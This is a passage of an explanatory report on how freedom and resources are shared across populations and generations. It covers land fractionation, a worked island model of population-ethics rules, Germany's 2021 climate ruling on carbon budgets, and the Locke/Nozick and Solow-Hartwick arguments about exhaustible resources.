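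The programme ended in November 2022. LaCounte told Congress in January 2024 that, without sustained efforts, fractionation would exceed its earlier level in about 14 years. In 2009, a senior Interior Department official had estimated that solving the problem would probably cost $6 billion to $8 billion. For the 2023 fiscal year, the administration asked for $80 million to continue buying land, and Congress provided $8 million for consolidation. At the programme's average price of about $570 an acre, $8 million would buy around 14,000 acres. The programme bought an average of nearly 300,000 acres a year over its ten years.

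Families also wait longer to find out who owns what. GAO reports that the Interior Department's caseload of estates rose from about 19,000 in 2013 to 55,000 in 2026. Most cases now take about four years to prepare and another year to decide. The department must process every estate, however small, and relatives may have to pay $20 to $85 for a single document that helps establish family history. If a 160-acre parcel had 1,150 equal owners, each share would be worth about $79 at the Buy-Back Program's average price, so one document could cost more than the inheritance.

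## A settlement with a fixed stock of options: total, average and other rules

Buying up shares can reduce the number of owners on a parcel, but it doesn't settle how many people should share the land. The rules for adding up freedom give very different answers, as a simple model shows. The model and its figures are this report's own arithmetic, not findings from the literature.

Suppose an island has 1,024 plots, each suited to a different kind of work. The settlers own equal numbers of plots, and nobody may use anyone else's. Each settler spends the day on one of their own plots, so they have as many options as plots. With N settlers, each has 1,024/N options, or log₂(1,024/N) bits of choice. The stock of options stays fixed here, although real newcomers also create options by building, teaching and trading.

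| Settlers | Options each | Bits each | Total options | Total bits | Total bits above a critical level of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 | 85.3 | 6.42 | 1,024 | 77 | 17 |
| 32 | 32 | 5 | 1,024 | 160 | 0 |
| 128 | 8 | 3 | 1,024 | 384 | −256 |
| 377 | 2.7 | 1.44 | 1,024 | 543 | −1,342 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0 | 1,024 | 0 | −5,120 |

### How many settlers each rule favours

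If we count options, the total is 1,024 however many settlers there are, because a newcomer gains as many plots as the others give up. Liberty is only redistributed, as Steiner claimed. The total rule therefore ranks one settler who owns the whole island equally with 1,024 settlers who own one plot each and have no choice about how to spend the day.

In bits, the total is N × log₂(1,024/N). When one more settler arrives and everyone shares again, the existing settlers together lose about 1.44 bits (log₂e), whether there are fifty of them or five hundred. The total rises as long as the newcomer gets more than that, which means more than e, or about 2.72, options. It therefore peaks at 1,024/e, or about 377 settlers, and then falls. If the settlers cannot split plots, the best number is about 341, with three plots each.

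The average rule favours a single settler, because the average is each settler's share, which is largest when nobody else is there. The least free settler has the same share as everyone else, so the worst-off-first rule also favours a single settler.

Under a critical level of 5 bits (32 options), a newcomer needs 5 bits to break even and another 1.44 to make up for what the others lose. That comes to 6.44 bits, or about 87 options. The nearest whole number of settlers is 12, with about 85 plots each. The result also depends on the unit. If we set the same level at 32 options but add up counts instead of bits, the total is 1,024 − 32N, which is highest with one settler.

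### Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion

Population ethics compares outcomes with different numbers of people, usually by their welfare, meaning how well their lives go. Its best-known problem comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains that if total welfare is what matters, then for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit found this unacceptable and named it the Repugnant Conclusion.

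Adding up bits leads to a counterpart for freedom, in which a large group with few options each can have a higher total than a small group with many. Going from 12 settlers with about 85 options each to 377 with fewer than three raises the total from 77 bits to 543. The size of the island sets a limit, since the total falls beyond 377 settlers. Without a fixed stock there is no limit. Ten people with 1,024 options each have a total of 100 bits, while 101 people with two options each have 101 bits, with only about a fiftieth as many options in all.

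Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, argues that we should accept Parfit's conclusion. His main argument compares three imagined worlds, which we can translate to the island. In the first, one settler owns 512 plots and the other 512 lie empty. In the second, she has two more plots and 255 newcomers have two each. She is freer than before and every newcomer has a choice, so this looks like an improvement. In the third, all the plots are shared equally, so 256 settlers have four each. Measured in bits, both the total and the average rise, and the shares become equal, so this also looks like an improvement. If both changes are improvements and "better than" is transitive, then a settlement of 256 people with four options each is better than a settlement of one person with 512.

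The argument depends on the empty plots. If the first settler owned all 1,024, nobody could join her without taking some of them, and the first step would no longer be good for everyone. Huemer's argument is therefore weaker when a resource is already fully in use, although he also defends the conclusion on other grounds.

He also offers two explanations for why the conclusion seems wrong to so many people. The first is that we tend to compare two worlds by asking which we would rather live in, which ignores how many others get to live. The second is that we are bad at imagining very large numbers. The first explanation fits the island well, since almost anyone would rather own 85 plots than three. But most people can picture 377 settlers, so if the crowded island still seems worse, a failure to grasp large numbers is probably not the reason.

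### The average rule and a birth that costs nothing

The average rule avoids the Repugnant Conclusion on the island, because no number of extra settlers can make up for smaller shares. Few philosophers accept the rule for welfare, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it ranks a single person above any population with very good lives, if that person's life is slightly better than theirs.

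The average rule's treatment of births is harder to defend. Suppose ten settlers own 100 plots each and 24 plots lie empty. A child is born and gets the 24. Nobody has lost anything, and the child has plenty of choice, but the average falls from 100 options to about 93. Measured in bits, the average also falls, from 6.64 to 6.46. The average rule therefore favours preventing the birth. So does the worst-off-first rule, because the least free person now has 24 options instead of 100. Under the total rule, the birth is an improvement in either unit.

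A defender of the average rule could point out that this problem disappears once every plot has an owner, because every newcomer then leaves someone else with less. But under the rule, having less than average would still count against the child, whether or not the child took anything from the others.

The average also depends on whose freedom we include. If we include everyone who has ever lived, the value of a birth today depends partly on how free the ancient Egyptians were. Huemer quotes Parfit's objection that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children". The philosopher Kalle Grill has defended a version that takes the average within each generation and then adds up the averages. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) reply that the value of a new life still depends on irrelevant other lives, and that the rule can rank an outcome higher even when everyone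 in it is worse off.

For example, suppose Ida has 10 bits and Ben has 4 in the first generation, and Cleo has 4 in the second. The averages are 7 and 4, which add up to 11. If each of them had one bit less and Ben were born a generation later, Ida would be alone in the first generation with 9 bits, and Ben and Cleo would have 3 each in the second. The averages would then be 9 and 3, which add up to 12.

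### Where to set the critical level

A critical level blocks the Repugnant Conclusion if it is higher than the level of the people in the crowded population. One could argue for setting it at the amount of freedom people need for a minimally good life. But the choice of level nearly determines the best population size, so people can choose a level that supports the size they already favour. At the best size, each settler has about 2.72 times the critical number of options. A level of two options gives about 188 settlers with five or six plots each, while a level of 32 gives 12 settlers with 85 each.

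With a critical level, adding people who have a good deal of choice can also lower the total. At a level of 5 bits, someone with 16 options has 4 bits and so counts as −1, while someone with no choice counts as −5. Adding six people with 16 options each therefore lowers the total more than adding one person with no choice.

This resembles what population ethicists call the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add some people with bad lives than a larger number with good ones. The average rule has the same problem. If ten people have 10 bits each, adding one person with no choice (0 bits) lowers the average to 9.1, while adding twenty people with 256 options (8 bits) each lowers it to 8.7. Huemer considers an even stronger result for critical levels, that any world of tormented people would be better than a large enough world of people whose lives are barely worth living. He finds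 this much less plausible than Parfit's conclusion.

Economists are still looking for rules without either fault. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) examines whether a ranking can avoid both conclusions while meeting standard conditions, such as the condition that moving welfare from rich to poor should not make things worse. The paper leaves open whether population ethics should try to avoid these conclusions.

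### How far the Repugnant Conclusion spreads

In *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, Budolfson and Spears (2022) argue that no plausible rule can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, so it is no reason to reject the total rule in particular. They consider choices about whom to add to a population when the choice does not affect its existing members.

Suppose 1,000 people have no choice, or 0 bits each. Adding ten people with 1,024 options each would raise the average to about 0.10 bits. Adding 200 people with two options each would raise it to 0.17. The average rule favours adding the 200 people with almost no choice over the ten with a great deal. Budolfson and Spears prove that total and average rules lead to cases of this kind, whether or not they give extra weight to the worse off. Variable-value rules, under which each extra person adds less as the population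 grows, also lead to such cases. Critical-level and worst-off-first rules lead to an extended version of them.

The people a choice cannot affect include everyone who lived in the past. Suppose 1,000 earlier settlers had no choice but left all the plots intact. If we average over everyone who ever lived on the island, the best number of new settlers rises from one to about 284, with three or four plots each. The more such earlier settlers there were, the closer this number gets to 377, the best number under the total rule. A defender of the average rule can reply that it still avoids the Repugnant Conclusion when there is no earlier population, but every real population has a past. Budolfson and Spears also expect future people to be better off than past people on average.

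They also propose testing policies against a whole family of rules. The value of an outcome is the average, minus any critical level, multiplied by n<sup>α</sup>, where n is the number of people. Setting α to 0 gives the average rule and setting it to 1 gives the total rule. On an island with no past and no critical level, the results are:

| α | Best number of settlers | Plots each |
|---|---|---|
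| 1 | 377 | 2.7 |
| ½ | 139 | 7.4 |
| ¼ | 19 | 54 |
| 0 | 1 | 1,024 |

Budolfson and Spears think that many real policies, including rapid cuts in carbon emissions, are best under every plausible rule. One reason is that governments can choose only among a few broad policies. The rules disagree about the island because the choice there is the number of people itself, and the model allows any number from 1 to 1,024.

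### No freedom below zero

Welfare can be negative. Huemer sets its zero at a state in which it makes no difference whether a person goes on living or ceases to exist, and any worse state is below zero. Under the total rule for welfare, a birth into constant agony is therefore a loss, even if it makes nobody else worse off.

Nobody can have fewer than zero options, so freedom has no such negative range. Under the total rule, a newcomer can therefore lower the total only by leaving other people with fewer options. If a child were born into a locked room with a choice of two beds, the total would rise by one bit, and a thousand such children would add a thousand bits. To count these births as bad, we would have to consider something besides freedom, such as welfare, or set a critical level, which gives amounts of freedom below it a negative value.

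Having no options is a natural zero for the amount of freedom, but it is not obviously the level at which a new life is neutral, since a contented monk may have very little choice and a miserable heir may have a great deal. Having no options also differs from not existing. A prisoner tied to a chair has an empty or nearly empty opportunity set, while someone who was never born has no opportunity set.

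That makes it hard to call a newcomer's options a gain for the newcomer. *Critical-level utilitarianism and the population-ethics dilemma* (1997) rejects the idea that possible people benefit by coming into existence, and adds that rights-based theories have a similar problem because someone must exist to hold a right. An extra free person might still make the outcome better, but not by making anyone freer than they would otherwise have been.

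The unit also affects the zero point. A person with exactly one option adds 1 to a total of options but nothing to a total of bits. For a person with no options, the number of bits is undefined because zero has no logarithm.

### Schmidt's rule for sharing freedom

In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Freedom and its Distribution* (2013), Schmidt worked out in detail how a society should distribute freedom among a fixed number of people. He set aside changes in population because he thought the problems too difficult to solve there. At the time he accepted Kramer's answer to the two prisons, so he was willing to treat a society's freedom as the sum of its members' freedom.

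He still rejected maximising that sum. Extra freedom tends to be worth less to people who already have a lot of it, partly because more options mean more information to gather and more missed opportunities to regret. It can also be unfair to make some people much less free so that others gain more.

Schmidt then considered the rule that everyone should have enough freedom. If 10 units were enough and reaching that level took absolute priority, it would be better for four people to have 10 units each than for three to have 100,000 and the fourth to have 9. He found that implausible. He also doubted that reaching any particular level would suddenly make further gains less important.

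Strict equality is no better as a rule. If equality always came first, it would be better for two people to have 5 units each than for one to have 1,000 and the other 1,005. Giving everyone the same specific freedoms would be even worse if freedom includes ability, as Schmidt believes. It would mean taking away a woman's ability to become pregnant because other people lack it.

His own rule combines extra weight for the less free with a separate penalty for inequality:

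value = a × (sum of f(each person's freedom)) − b × (inequality)

The function f rises more and more slowly as a person's freedom increases, and a and b set the balance between the two parts. When outcomes are uncertain, Schmidt weights them by their probability.

He uses gambles to explain why he needs both parts. Suppose two people each have an even chance of 2 or 4 units of freedom. Their luck could be opposite, so that one gets 4 when the other gets 2, or it could be the same. The weighted sum is equal either way, but Schmidt thinks it fairer if they share the same luck, and the penalty for inequality captures that. He also needs the function f because it gives a reason to choose a safe level of freedom over a risky one for a single person, which the penalty does not.

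On the island, shares are equal and the penalty is zero, so the best number of settlers depends on f. If f is the logarithm, the best number is 377. If f is the square root, the sum is 32√N, which rises until there are 1,024 settlers with one plot each. If f is the logarithm minus 5, the best number is 12. Subtracting 5 from everyone's score makes a difference only because the number of people can change, so using Schmidt's rule also requires deciding where f should be zero.

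Nobody seems to have published a theory of freedom that makes this decision, though a brief search could have missed one. In *Citizens in Appropriate Numbers*, Meijers (2017) observes that political philosophers often take population size as given, and asks whether justice allows us to speak of too few or too many people.

The closest formal work may be *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026), which ranks societies of different sizes by the income opportunities of the groups within them. One of its conditions is that replacing a population with several identical copies of itself leaves social welfare unchanged. If we apply this to options, 24 people with 85 options each are as good as 12 people with 85 each. Both are better than 24 people with about 43 each, so with a fixed stock of plots it is always better to halve the population, and the best population is again a single settler.

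### Shrinking populations and the option of having children

If the plots stay in good order, halving the island's population gives each remaining settler one more bit. The average therefore rises, but the total can rise or fall because it is summed over half as many people. The total rises from 333 bits to 543 when the population falls from 754 to 377, then falls to 460 when the population halves again to about 188. With a critical level of 5 bits, a falling population counts as an improvement until only 12 settlers remain.

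These figures do not show why the population fell. If we count only people alive today, a death and one fewer birth each reduce the population by one, and the average rule can favour either. If we count everyone who ever lives, a settler who dies young is still counted, but with fewer lifetime options. An AI objective that adds up people's power would also require choosing whom to count.

Having children is also an option, and a rivalrous one on the island, because every birth leaves the others with smaller shares. Suppose each settler can decide whether to have a child, whatever work they choose that day. This doubles the combinations open to each of them, which adds one bit per settler. The total becomes N × log₂(2,048/N), and the best number of settlers doubles from 377 to about 753.

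With 512 settlers, for example, each has one bit from their two plots and another from the choice about children, for a total of 1,024 bits. A ban on births would immediately halve that total. If the choice about children is left out of the count, a fall from 512 settlers to 377 would raise the total by about 31 bits. If the later settlers regain that choice and it is counted both before and after the fall, the total drops by about 104 bits. The average rule still favours one settler, but a ban would lower the average too while it lasted.

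Actual limits on births may remove the option without reducing the population much. Budolfson and Spears show that, across developing countries, the number of children women have closely follows the number they say they want. In China, the average fell from about six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than four in 1980, before the one-child policy began. Demographers still disagree about how much of the later decline the policy caused.

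## The German climate ruling of 2021: a carbon budget as a budget of freedom

The island's settlers share their plots at the same time, and a day's work doesn't use them up. Other resources run down with use, so the people who use them first decide how much is left. In March 2021, Germany's constitutional court treated the carbon dioxide (CO₂) that the country can still emit as such a resource. It held that the law must not let people emit so much now that drastic restrictions follow later.

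The case concerned the Federal Climate Change Act of 2019, which required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030. The Act set yearly maximums for energy, industry, transport and other sectors until then. It also aimed for greenhouse gas neutrality by 2050, but gave no figures for the years after 2030 and left the government to set them in 2025. Children and adults in Germany, two environmental associations, and residents of Bangladesh and Nepal complained to the court that Germany was doing too little.

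### How emissions now become restrictions later

According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), the official English text of the ruling, almost everything people do in Germany, including putting up buildings and wearing clothes, directly or indirectly causes some CO₂ emissions. A strict enough limit on emissions would therefore restrict nearly every freedom.

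CO₂ stays in the air so long that warming depends roughly on the total amount people have emitted over time, and nobody yet knows how to remove it on a large scale. Any limit on warming therefore leaves a fixed amount that the world can still emit, known as a carbon budget. Every tonne emitted in 2025 leaves one tonne less in the budget for 2035.

The Court held that the constitution limits the freedom of people in 2035 to exceed the carbon budget. Article 20a of Germany's Basic Law obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, partly for future generations, and the judges read this as a duty to take climate action and eventually make the country climate-neutral. They took the warming limit from parliament, which had based the Federal Climate Change Act on the Paris Agreement's aim of keeping warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. The duty can give way to other constitutional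 interests, but it gains weight as climate change gets worse. The constitution therefore permits, and increasingly requires, tougher restrictions as the budget runs down.

Emissions allowed today have what the judges called an "advance interference-like effect" on later freedom. When the state bans someone from driving, it interferes with that person's freedom and has to justify the ban. The Act contained no such ban, but by allowing high emissions until 2030, it made harsh bans more likely afterwards, when nobody could undo the emissions. The judges therefore required the state to justify allowing those emissions straight away.

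The judges described fundamental rights as "intertemporal guarantees of freedom", meaning that a person's rights today also protect the freedom they will need later. Krämer-Hoppe, in *The Climate Protection Order of the Federal Constitutional Court of Germany*, calls this a new dimension of human rights. The judges applied the proportionality test, which German courts use to decide whether a burden on someone's rights is reasonable for what it achieves. Applied over time, the test means that one generation may not use up much of the budget while making only a small part of the cuts if later generations would then face drastic cuts and serious losses of freedom. The complainants called this prospect an "emergency stop".

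How much freedom people would lose in an emergency stop depends on the alternatives they have. A ban on transport emissions takes little away if vehicles, and the factories that make them, already run without CO₂, but it leaves people stranded if they don't. The amount of freedom a tonne of CO₂ allows is therefore not fixed. Alternatives take time to develop and spread, and high early emissions use up that time along with the budget.

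### The budget before and after 2030

The Court took its main figure from the German Advisory Council on the Environment, a group of experts that advises the government. The council used global budgets from the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, and aimed for a 67 per cent chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C. It gave Germany 1.1 per cent of the global budget, the country's share of world population in 2016. That left Germany 6.7 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of CO₂ to emit from 2020 onwards, about nine and a half years of emissions at the 2019 rate.

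The Act's yearly maximums from 2020 to 2030 added up to around 7 gigatonnes of greenhouse gases. CO₂ makes up about 88 per cent of Germany's greenhouse gases, so the judges estimated that the Act allowed a little over 6 gigatonnes of CO₂ and left less than 1. Taking 88 per cent of exactly 7 gigatonnes gives this comparison:

| | 2020 to 2030 | 2031 to 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of years | 11 | 20 |
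| CO₂ available | 6.16 gigatonnes | 0.54 gigatonnes |
| Share of the budget | 92% | 8% |
| Average per year | 560 million tonnes | 27 million tonnes |

For every tonne that people in Germany could emit in an average year up to 2030, they could emit about 50 kilograms in an average year afterwards. If emissions continued at the rate the Act allowed for 2030, the 0.54 gigatonnes remaining in the budget would last just over a year, though the judges said they would barely last a year.

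Even this estimate may be too high. The Act gave figures for the energy sector in only three of the eleven years, but it required emissions to fall as steadily as possible in between. If they fell in a straight line between those years, the total would be about 7.45 gigatonnes of greenhouse gases, of which about 6.55 would be CO₂. That leaves 0.15 gigatonnes, or less than four months' worth of emissions. The Act's figures also left out land use and Germany's share of international flights and shipping.

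By the same calculation, CO₂ emissions would fall by about 24 million tonnes a year, from 715 million in 2020 to 478 million in 2030, and would then have to stop almost at once. If they instead fell by 40 million tonnes a year from the start, about 1 gigatonne of the budget would remain at the end of 2030, and it would last until about 2038. Cutting emissions two-thirds faster in the 2020s would therefore avoid the sudden stop, but Germany would have to reach neutrality about twelve years earlier than the Act planned.

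These figures are less exact than they look. The IPCC warned that uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions could shift the global budget by 400 gigatonnes either way. Germany's 1.1 per cent share of that is 4.4 gigatonnes, so from this uncertainty alone, the national budget could be anywhere from 2.3 to 11.1 gigatonnes.

Because of such doubts, the Court did not strike down the 2030 target. It unanimously held the Act unconstitutional only insofar as it lacked adequate rules for emission cuts after 2030, and it gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to supply them. Parliament had to set the later yearly emission amounts, or at least the main criteria for them, instead of leaving this to the government.

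A timetable can protect freedom without enlarging the carbon budget. If parliament announces early that transport will soon have only a small emissions allowance, firms have a reason to develop alternatives, and workers can consider this when they choose a career or a place to work. The limit may then restrict them only slightly when it takes effect.

### Living complainants and unborn people

The Court upheld the rights of people who were already alive. Several of the complainants were children, and a ten-year-old in 2021 would be 20 in 2031, when the harsher restrictions might begin. The judges held that unborn people and future generations do not yet have fundamental rights. The state does have a duty to protect future generations, but the duty is "objective", meaning that no particular person has a right to enforce it. The two environmental associations, which presented themselves as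 "advocates of nature", could not enforce it either.

Relying on living people's complaints avoids the non-identity problem, which is that today's policies affect who will be born, so they seem unable to make those people worse off than they would have been. But it also limits the new right to living people's lifetimes. If a law shifted a burden to 2150, hardly anyone alive today could complain of losing freedom then. Unborn people may still benefit from the complaints, since someone born in 2031 will live under the same emission limits in 2050 as someone born in 2011.

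Behrendt (2024), in *Intertemporaler Schutz grundrechtlicher Freiheit*, argues that the Court's concept does not work because fundamental rights cannot have a dimension in time. In her view, they establish legal relationships among people and between people and the state, and protection over time arises within those relationships. She thinks the Court's account obscures the fact that duties to future right-holders also rest fully on fundamental rights. Such duties are hard to construct because the state would have to owe something to people who do not yet hold the right. The judges did not have to explain how this is possible, since the complainants already had rights, but Behrendt considers the question unavoidable. It matters most for harms that will occur after everyone now alive has died.

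The complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal were alive too, and the Court accepted that climate change exposes them to particular danger. The new right did not help them, because it protects people from harsh German restrictions after 2030, which would not apply there. These complainants also argued that Germany had failed to protect them from climate change itself. The judges left open whether Germany has a duty to protect people abroad in this way. They reasoned that if it does, the duty must differ from the one owed to people in Germany, because Germany cannot build dykes or restore forests in another country. They held that Germany had in any case done enough by ratifying the Paris Agreement and passing laws to limit its emissions.

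An extra tonne emitted in Germany may leave a German with fewer lawful options in 2035 and add to the risk that a Bangladeshi farmer's field floods. The right to freedom over time covers the German's loss but not the farmer's, so the count includes only people who live under German law.

### Germany's share of the world's budget

Buser (2022), in *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity*, argues that the Court created a right it could not properly apply. Without an estimate of Germany's budget, judges cannot tell whether a law divides the cuts fairly between the years before and after 2030. Yet the Court held that the Basic Law does not fix Germany's share of the world's budget, and the Paris Agreement does not fix it either, since it lets each country determine its own contribution under broad principles of fairness. Buser concludes that the new right has mainly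 symbolic value unless courts can narrow the budget.

Buser's solution is to set an upper limit on Germany's share of the carbon budget. Equal shares per person would give an industrialised country more than most other methods, which take account of its past emissions or its ability to pay. Dividing the budget according to current emissions would give Germany even more, but Buser considers that hardly compatible with the Paris principles. Judges could therefore hold Germany to an equal share per person without deciding which division is fairest. He would also put the burden of proof on the state when the science is uncertain, because the dangers are so great.

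An upper limit of this kind still depends on the temperature target and the accepted risk of missing it. *The German Climate Verdict, Human Rights, Paris Target, and EU Climate Law* (2023) uses an 83 per cent chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. Germany's equal share from 2020 onwards then falls to 3 gigatonnes, which by the article's estimate the country would use up by 2023. So equal shares per person can give a budget that lasts into the 2030s or one that has already run out.

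The Court can partly answer Buser, because its remedy doesn't depend on an exact figure for the budget. A risk that the budget will be nearly used up by 2030 is enough to require a plan. But a plan can meet that requirement and still allow too many emissions in total.

### Which is the greater threat to freedom?

*The German Climate Verdict, Human Rights, Paris Target, and EU Climate Law* also argues that the Court treated late, drastic climate policy as a greater threat to freedom than climate change itself. Food and water shortages, forced migration and war could take away far more options than a ban on petrol cars. The article cites estimates that the consequences of inaction would cost about five times as much as ambitious climate policy. It draws heavily on the work of Felix Ekardt, who represented the first group of complainants, so it is not a neutral account.

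However, the Court applied a stricter test to harm from later restrictions than to harm from climate change. For climate harm, it asked whether the state had done nothing, chosen plainly unsuitable measures or fallen far short of what was needed. It found no violation, partly because Germany could adapt to warming through measures such as protecting against floods and cooling cities. For later restrictions, it asked whether the burdens were proportionate over time.

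The article argues that judges can tell parliament "not like this" and leave it to find another way of protecting people from a danger. This is its reply to a possible defence of the Court, that judges are better placed to review a particular restriction than to choose among the countless ways of protecting people. The article also argues that the state helps to cause climate change by approving coal-fired power stations and allocating emission permits, so people should be able to invoke their rights against what the state does, as they would against a ban.

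The measures of freedom described earlier give some support to this criticism. Steiner's ratio counts obstacles created by other people, whether or not those obstacles are laws. If other people's emissions made a flood worse, the road closures it causes may count as a loss of freedom, just as a driving ban does.

### The targets after 2021

The German legislature went further than the ruling required. It raised the emissions cut for 2030 from 55 to 65 per cent, added a target of 88 per cent for 2040 and moved the deadline for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. Buser notes that new obligations under EU law also pushed it in this direction.

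If CO₂ falls in straight lines between the new targets, starting from 715 million tonnes in 2020 and keeping its 88 per cent share of greenhouse gas emissions, it would fall by about 33 million tonnes a year in the 2020s and about 25 million a year after that, without a sudden drop. But total CO₂ emissions would be about 8.8 gigatonnes, roughly 2 gigatonnes over the Advisory Council's budget. The new path spreads the cuts more evenly partly by accepting more warming. Protecting people from sudden restrictions is therefore different from protecting them from climate change, as the Court's critics argued.

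In January 2022, the Court declined to hear complaints that individual German states had done too little. No state had its own emissions budget, so the Court could not find that a state's laws were using one up. The European Court of Human Rights dealt more directly with harm from climate change in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), in which an association of older Swiss women challenged their country's climate policy. It held that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, partly because the country had not quantified its emission limits, through a carbon budget or otherwise.

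In 2024, Germany amended the Act so that the government judges progress mainly by total emissions over several years instead of sector by sector. The targets for 2030, 2040 and 2045 stayed the same, but environmental groups and individuals lodged new constitutional complaints. In March 2025, parliament wrote climate neutrality by 2045 into the Basic Law, though only as one purpose of a €500 billion investment fund. In July 2025, the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion that states have legal duties to protect the climate, and it treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting those duties.

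By the start of 2026, emissions under the 2019 Act would have used up about 3.9 of the 6.7 gigatonnes, more than the entire budget of roughly 3.5 gigatonnes that some of the complainants had put forward for Germany.

### What a fair share over time could mean

If the budget is a stock of freedom to spread over time, it can be divided into equal yearly shares only if there is a last year. Otherwise, any fixed positive share, however small, would eventually exhaust it. Over the 31 years from 2020 to 2050, 6.7 gigatonnes comes to about 216 million tonnes a year, less than a third of what the 2019 Act allowed for 2020. Over a thousand years, it comes to 6.7 million tonnes a year.

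The Court required each generation to leave the natural foundations of life in such a condition that later generations can preserve them without "radical abstinence". It did not require equal shares, so early generations may emit far more than later ones, as long as they develop alternatives in time. This flexibility makes the rule workable, but the rule does not specify how much freedom each generation should have.

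The budget also does not adjust for later changes in Germany's population, because the Advisory Council based its figure on the country's share of the world's population in 2016. Buser describes a version of equal shares that uses average projected populations from 2010 to 2100. Under that version, a country whose share of the world's population is projected to grow would receive a larger budget today, partly on behalf of people not yet born.

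Later generations also inherit railways, machines and knowledge, which may give them options that earlier generations never had. A carbon budget cannot show how much of this inheritance would make up for the emissions no longer available to them.

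## An economy living on an exhaustible resource: what later generations must be left

Inherited railways, machines and knowledge make up for used resources only if they are worth at least as much as what earlier people owed. John Locke gave an early account of what people owe others when they take things. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argued that people can come to own unowned land by working on it, at least where there is "enough, and as good" left for others. Someone who drinks from a river harms nobody, because the next person still has the whole river, but nobody can use coal again once it has been burned.

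### Nozick's regress

Nozick (1974) sets out an argument in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* that Locke's condition rules out all permanent property once land runs short. Suppose 26 settlers, named A to Z, reach a valley with 25 good fields and claim them one at a time. Y takes the last field, which leaves Z with nothing as good to claim, so Y's claim breaks the condition. But then X, who claimed just before Y, left Y with no field that Y could rightfully take, so X's claim breaks the condition too. The same reasoning applies to W and each earlier settler, so even A's claim breaks the condition, although all 25 fields were free when A made it.

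Nozick thinks this argument overlooks the difference between two kinds of loss. Z can lose the chance to claim a field, and can also lose the use of land that used to be open to everyone. A strict reading of Locke's condition forbids both losses unless something makes up for them, while a weaker reading forbids only the loss of use. Under the weaker reading, Y may take the last field if Z can still graze animals on common land as before, so the regress never starts. Nozick adopts a version of the weaker reading. He adds that people may take something even when this would break the condition, if they compensate the others enough to leave them no worse off.

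Nozick leaves open the exact baseline for "no worse off", but he thinks it is low, because societies with private property produce much more than people could get from unowned land. He therefore thinks the condition matters only in emergencies. For example, if every water hole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may not charge whatever he likes.

In one of Nozick's examples, someone finds a medicinal substance in a remote place and takes all of it. At first this makes nobody worse off, because nobody else would have found it. As the years pass, it becomes more likely that someone else would have found it, so Nozick suggests that the finder's right to bequeath it might be limited. The same reasoning applies to an oil field that a company drilled in 1900 and that others would probably have found by 1950.

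The weaker reading helps less with oil than with land, because nobody can use oil that someone else has burned. A generation that burns a large part of the supply therefore has to rely on compensation. Nozick's baseline is low, so a modern economy would easily compensate its successors. Economists have studied a more demanding standard, under which later generations must be able to consume as much as earlier ones.

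### Solow and Hartwick on constant consumption

Solow (1973), in *Intergenerational equity and exhaustible resources*, a working paper that he published the following year, applied this standard to an economy that depends on a finite resource. In the simplest version of the model, yearly output is

Y = K<sup>a</sup> × R<sup>b</sup> × L<sup>1−a−b</sup>,

where K is capital such as machines and buildings, R is the amount of the resource used that year, and L is the number of workers. The exponent a is capital's share: 1 per cent more capital raises output by about a per cent. The exponent b is the resource's share in the same sense. People can consume output or turn it into new capital. The model assumes that capital never wears out, the resource costs nothing to extract, techniques never improve and the population stays the same.

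Output is zero in any year when people use none of the resource, but they can use less and less of it as they build up capital. Solow showed that consumption can stay constant forever if and only if capital's share of output is larger than the resource's.

John Hartwick's *Intergenerational Equity and the Investing of Rents from Exhaustible Resources* (1977) gives a saving rule that achieves it, under which each generation invests its resource rents in machines. Rent is the value of the resource used minus the cost of extracting it, and in this model it equals a fraction b of output. The rule keeps consumption constant if people also time their extraction efficiently, so that the value of a tonne left in the ground rises at a rate equal to the return on capital and nobody could gain by extracting it earlier or later.

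Suppose 100 people have 400 units of capital and 2,000 tonnes of the resource. Capital's share of output is 0.4 and the resource's share is 0.2. They begin by using 100 tonnes a year, a rate that would exhaust the stock in 20 years, and produce 100 units of output a year. Following Hartwick's rule, they invest 20 units a year and consume 80, or 0.8 each.

| Year | Capital | Tonnes used per year | Tonnes left | Output | Consumption |
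|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 100 | 2,000 | 100 | 80 |
| 20 | 800 | 25 | 1,000 | 100 | 80 |
| 60 | 1,600 | 6.25 | 500 | 100 | 80 |
| 180 | 4,000 | 1 | 200 | 100 | 80 |
| 380 | 8,000 | 0.25 | 100 | 100 | 80 |

Doubling capital would raise output by about 32 per cent if nothing else changed. Using a quarter as much of the resource cancels that gain exactly, so output stays at 100. Yearly use falls so quickly that the stock never runs out, although people use some every year. If the first generation had invested nothing and kept using 100 tonnes a year, each person would have consumed 1 unit instead of 0.8 for 20 years, and nothing after that.

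If we swapped the two shares, doubling capital would let people cut their use of the resource by only 29 per cent. Use would then fall so slowly that any constant level of consumption, however low, would eventually exhaust the stock.

### Where the rule can fail

An economy can invest all of this year's rents and still consume more than it can sustain. Suppose the 100 people start by using 200 tonnes a year instead of 100. Output rises to about 115 units and rents to 23, so they can invest all their rents and still consume 92. But 80 is the most they can consume for ever with the capital and resource they started with. They are following the saving rule but extracting too fast, which also makes the resource's price too low.

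Wear and tear is a more serious problem. If 2.5 per cent of capital wore out each year, replacing it would take 10 units of output at the start and all 100 by year 180, leaving nothing to consume. Better techniques could offset this, but the basic model doesn't include them.

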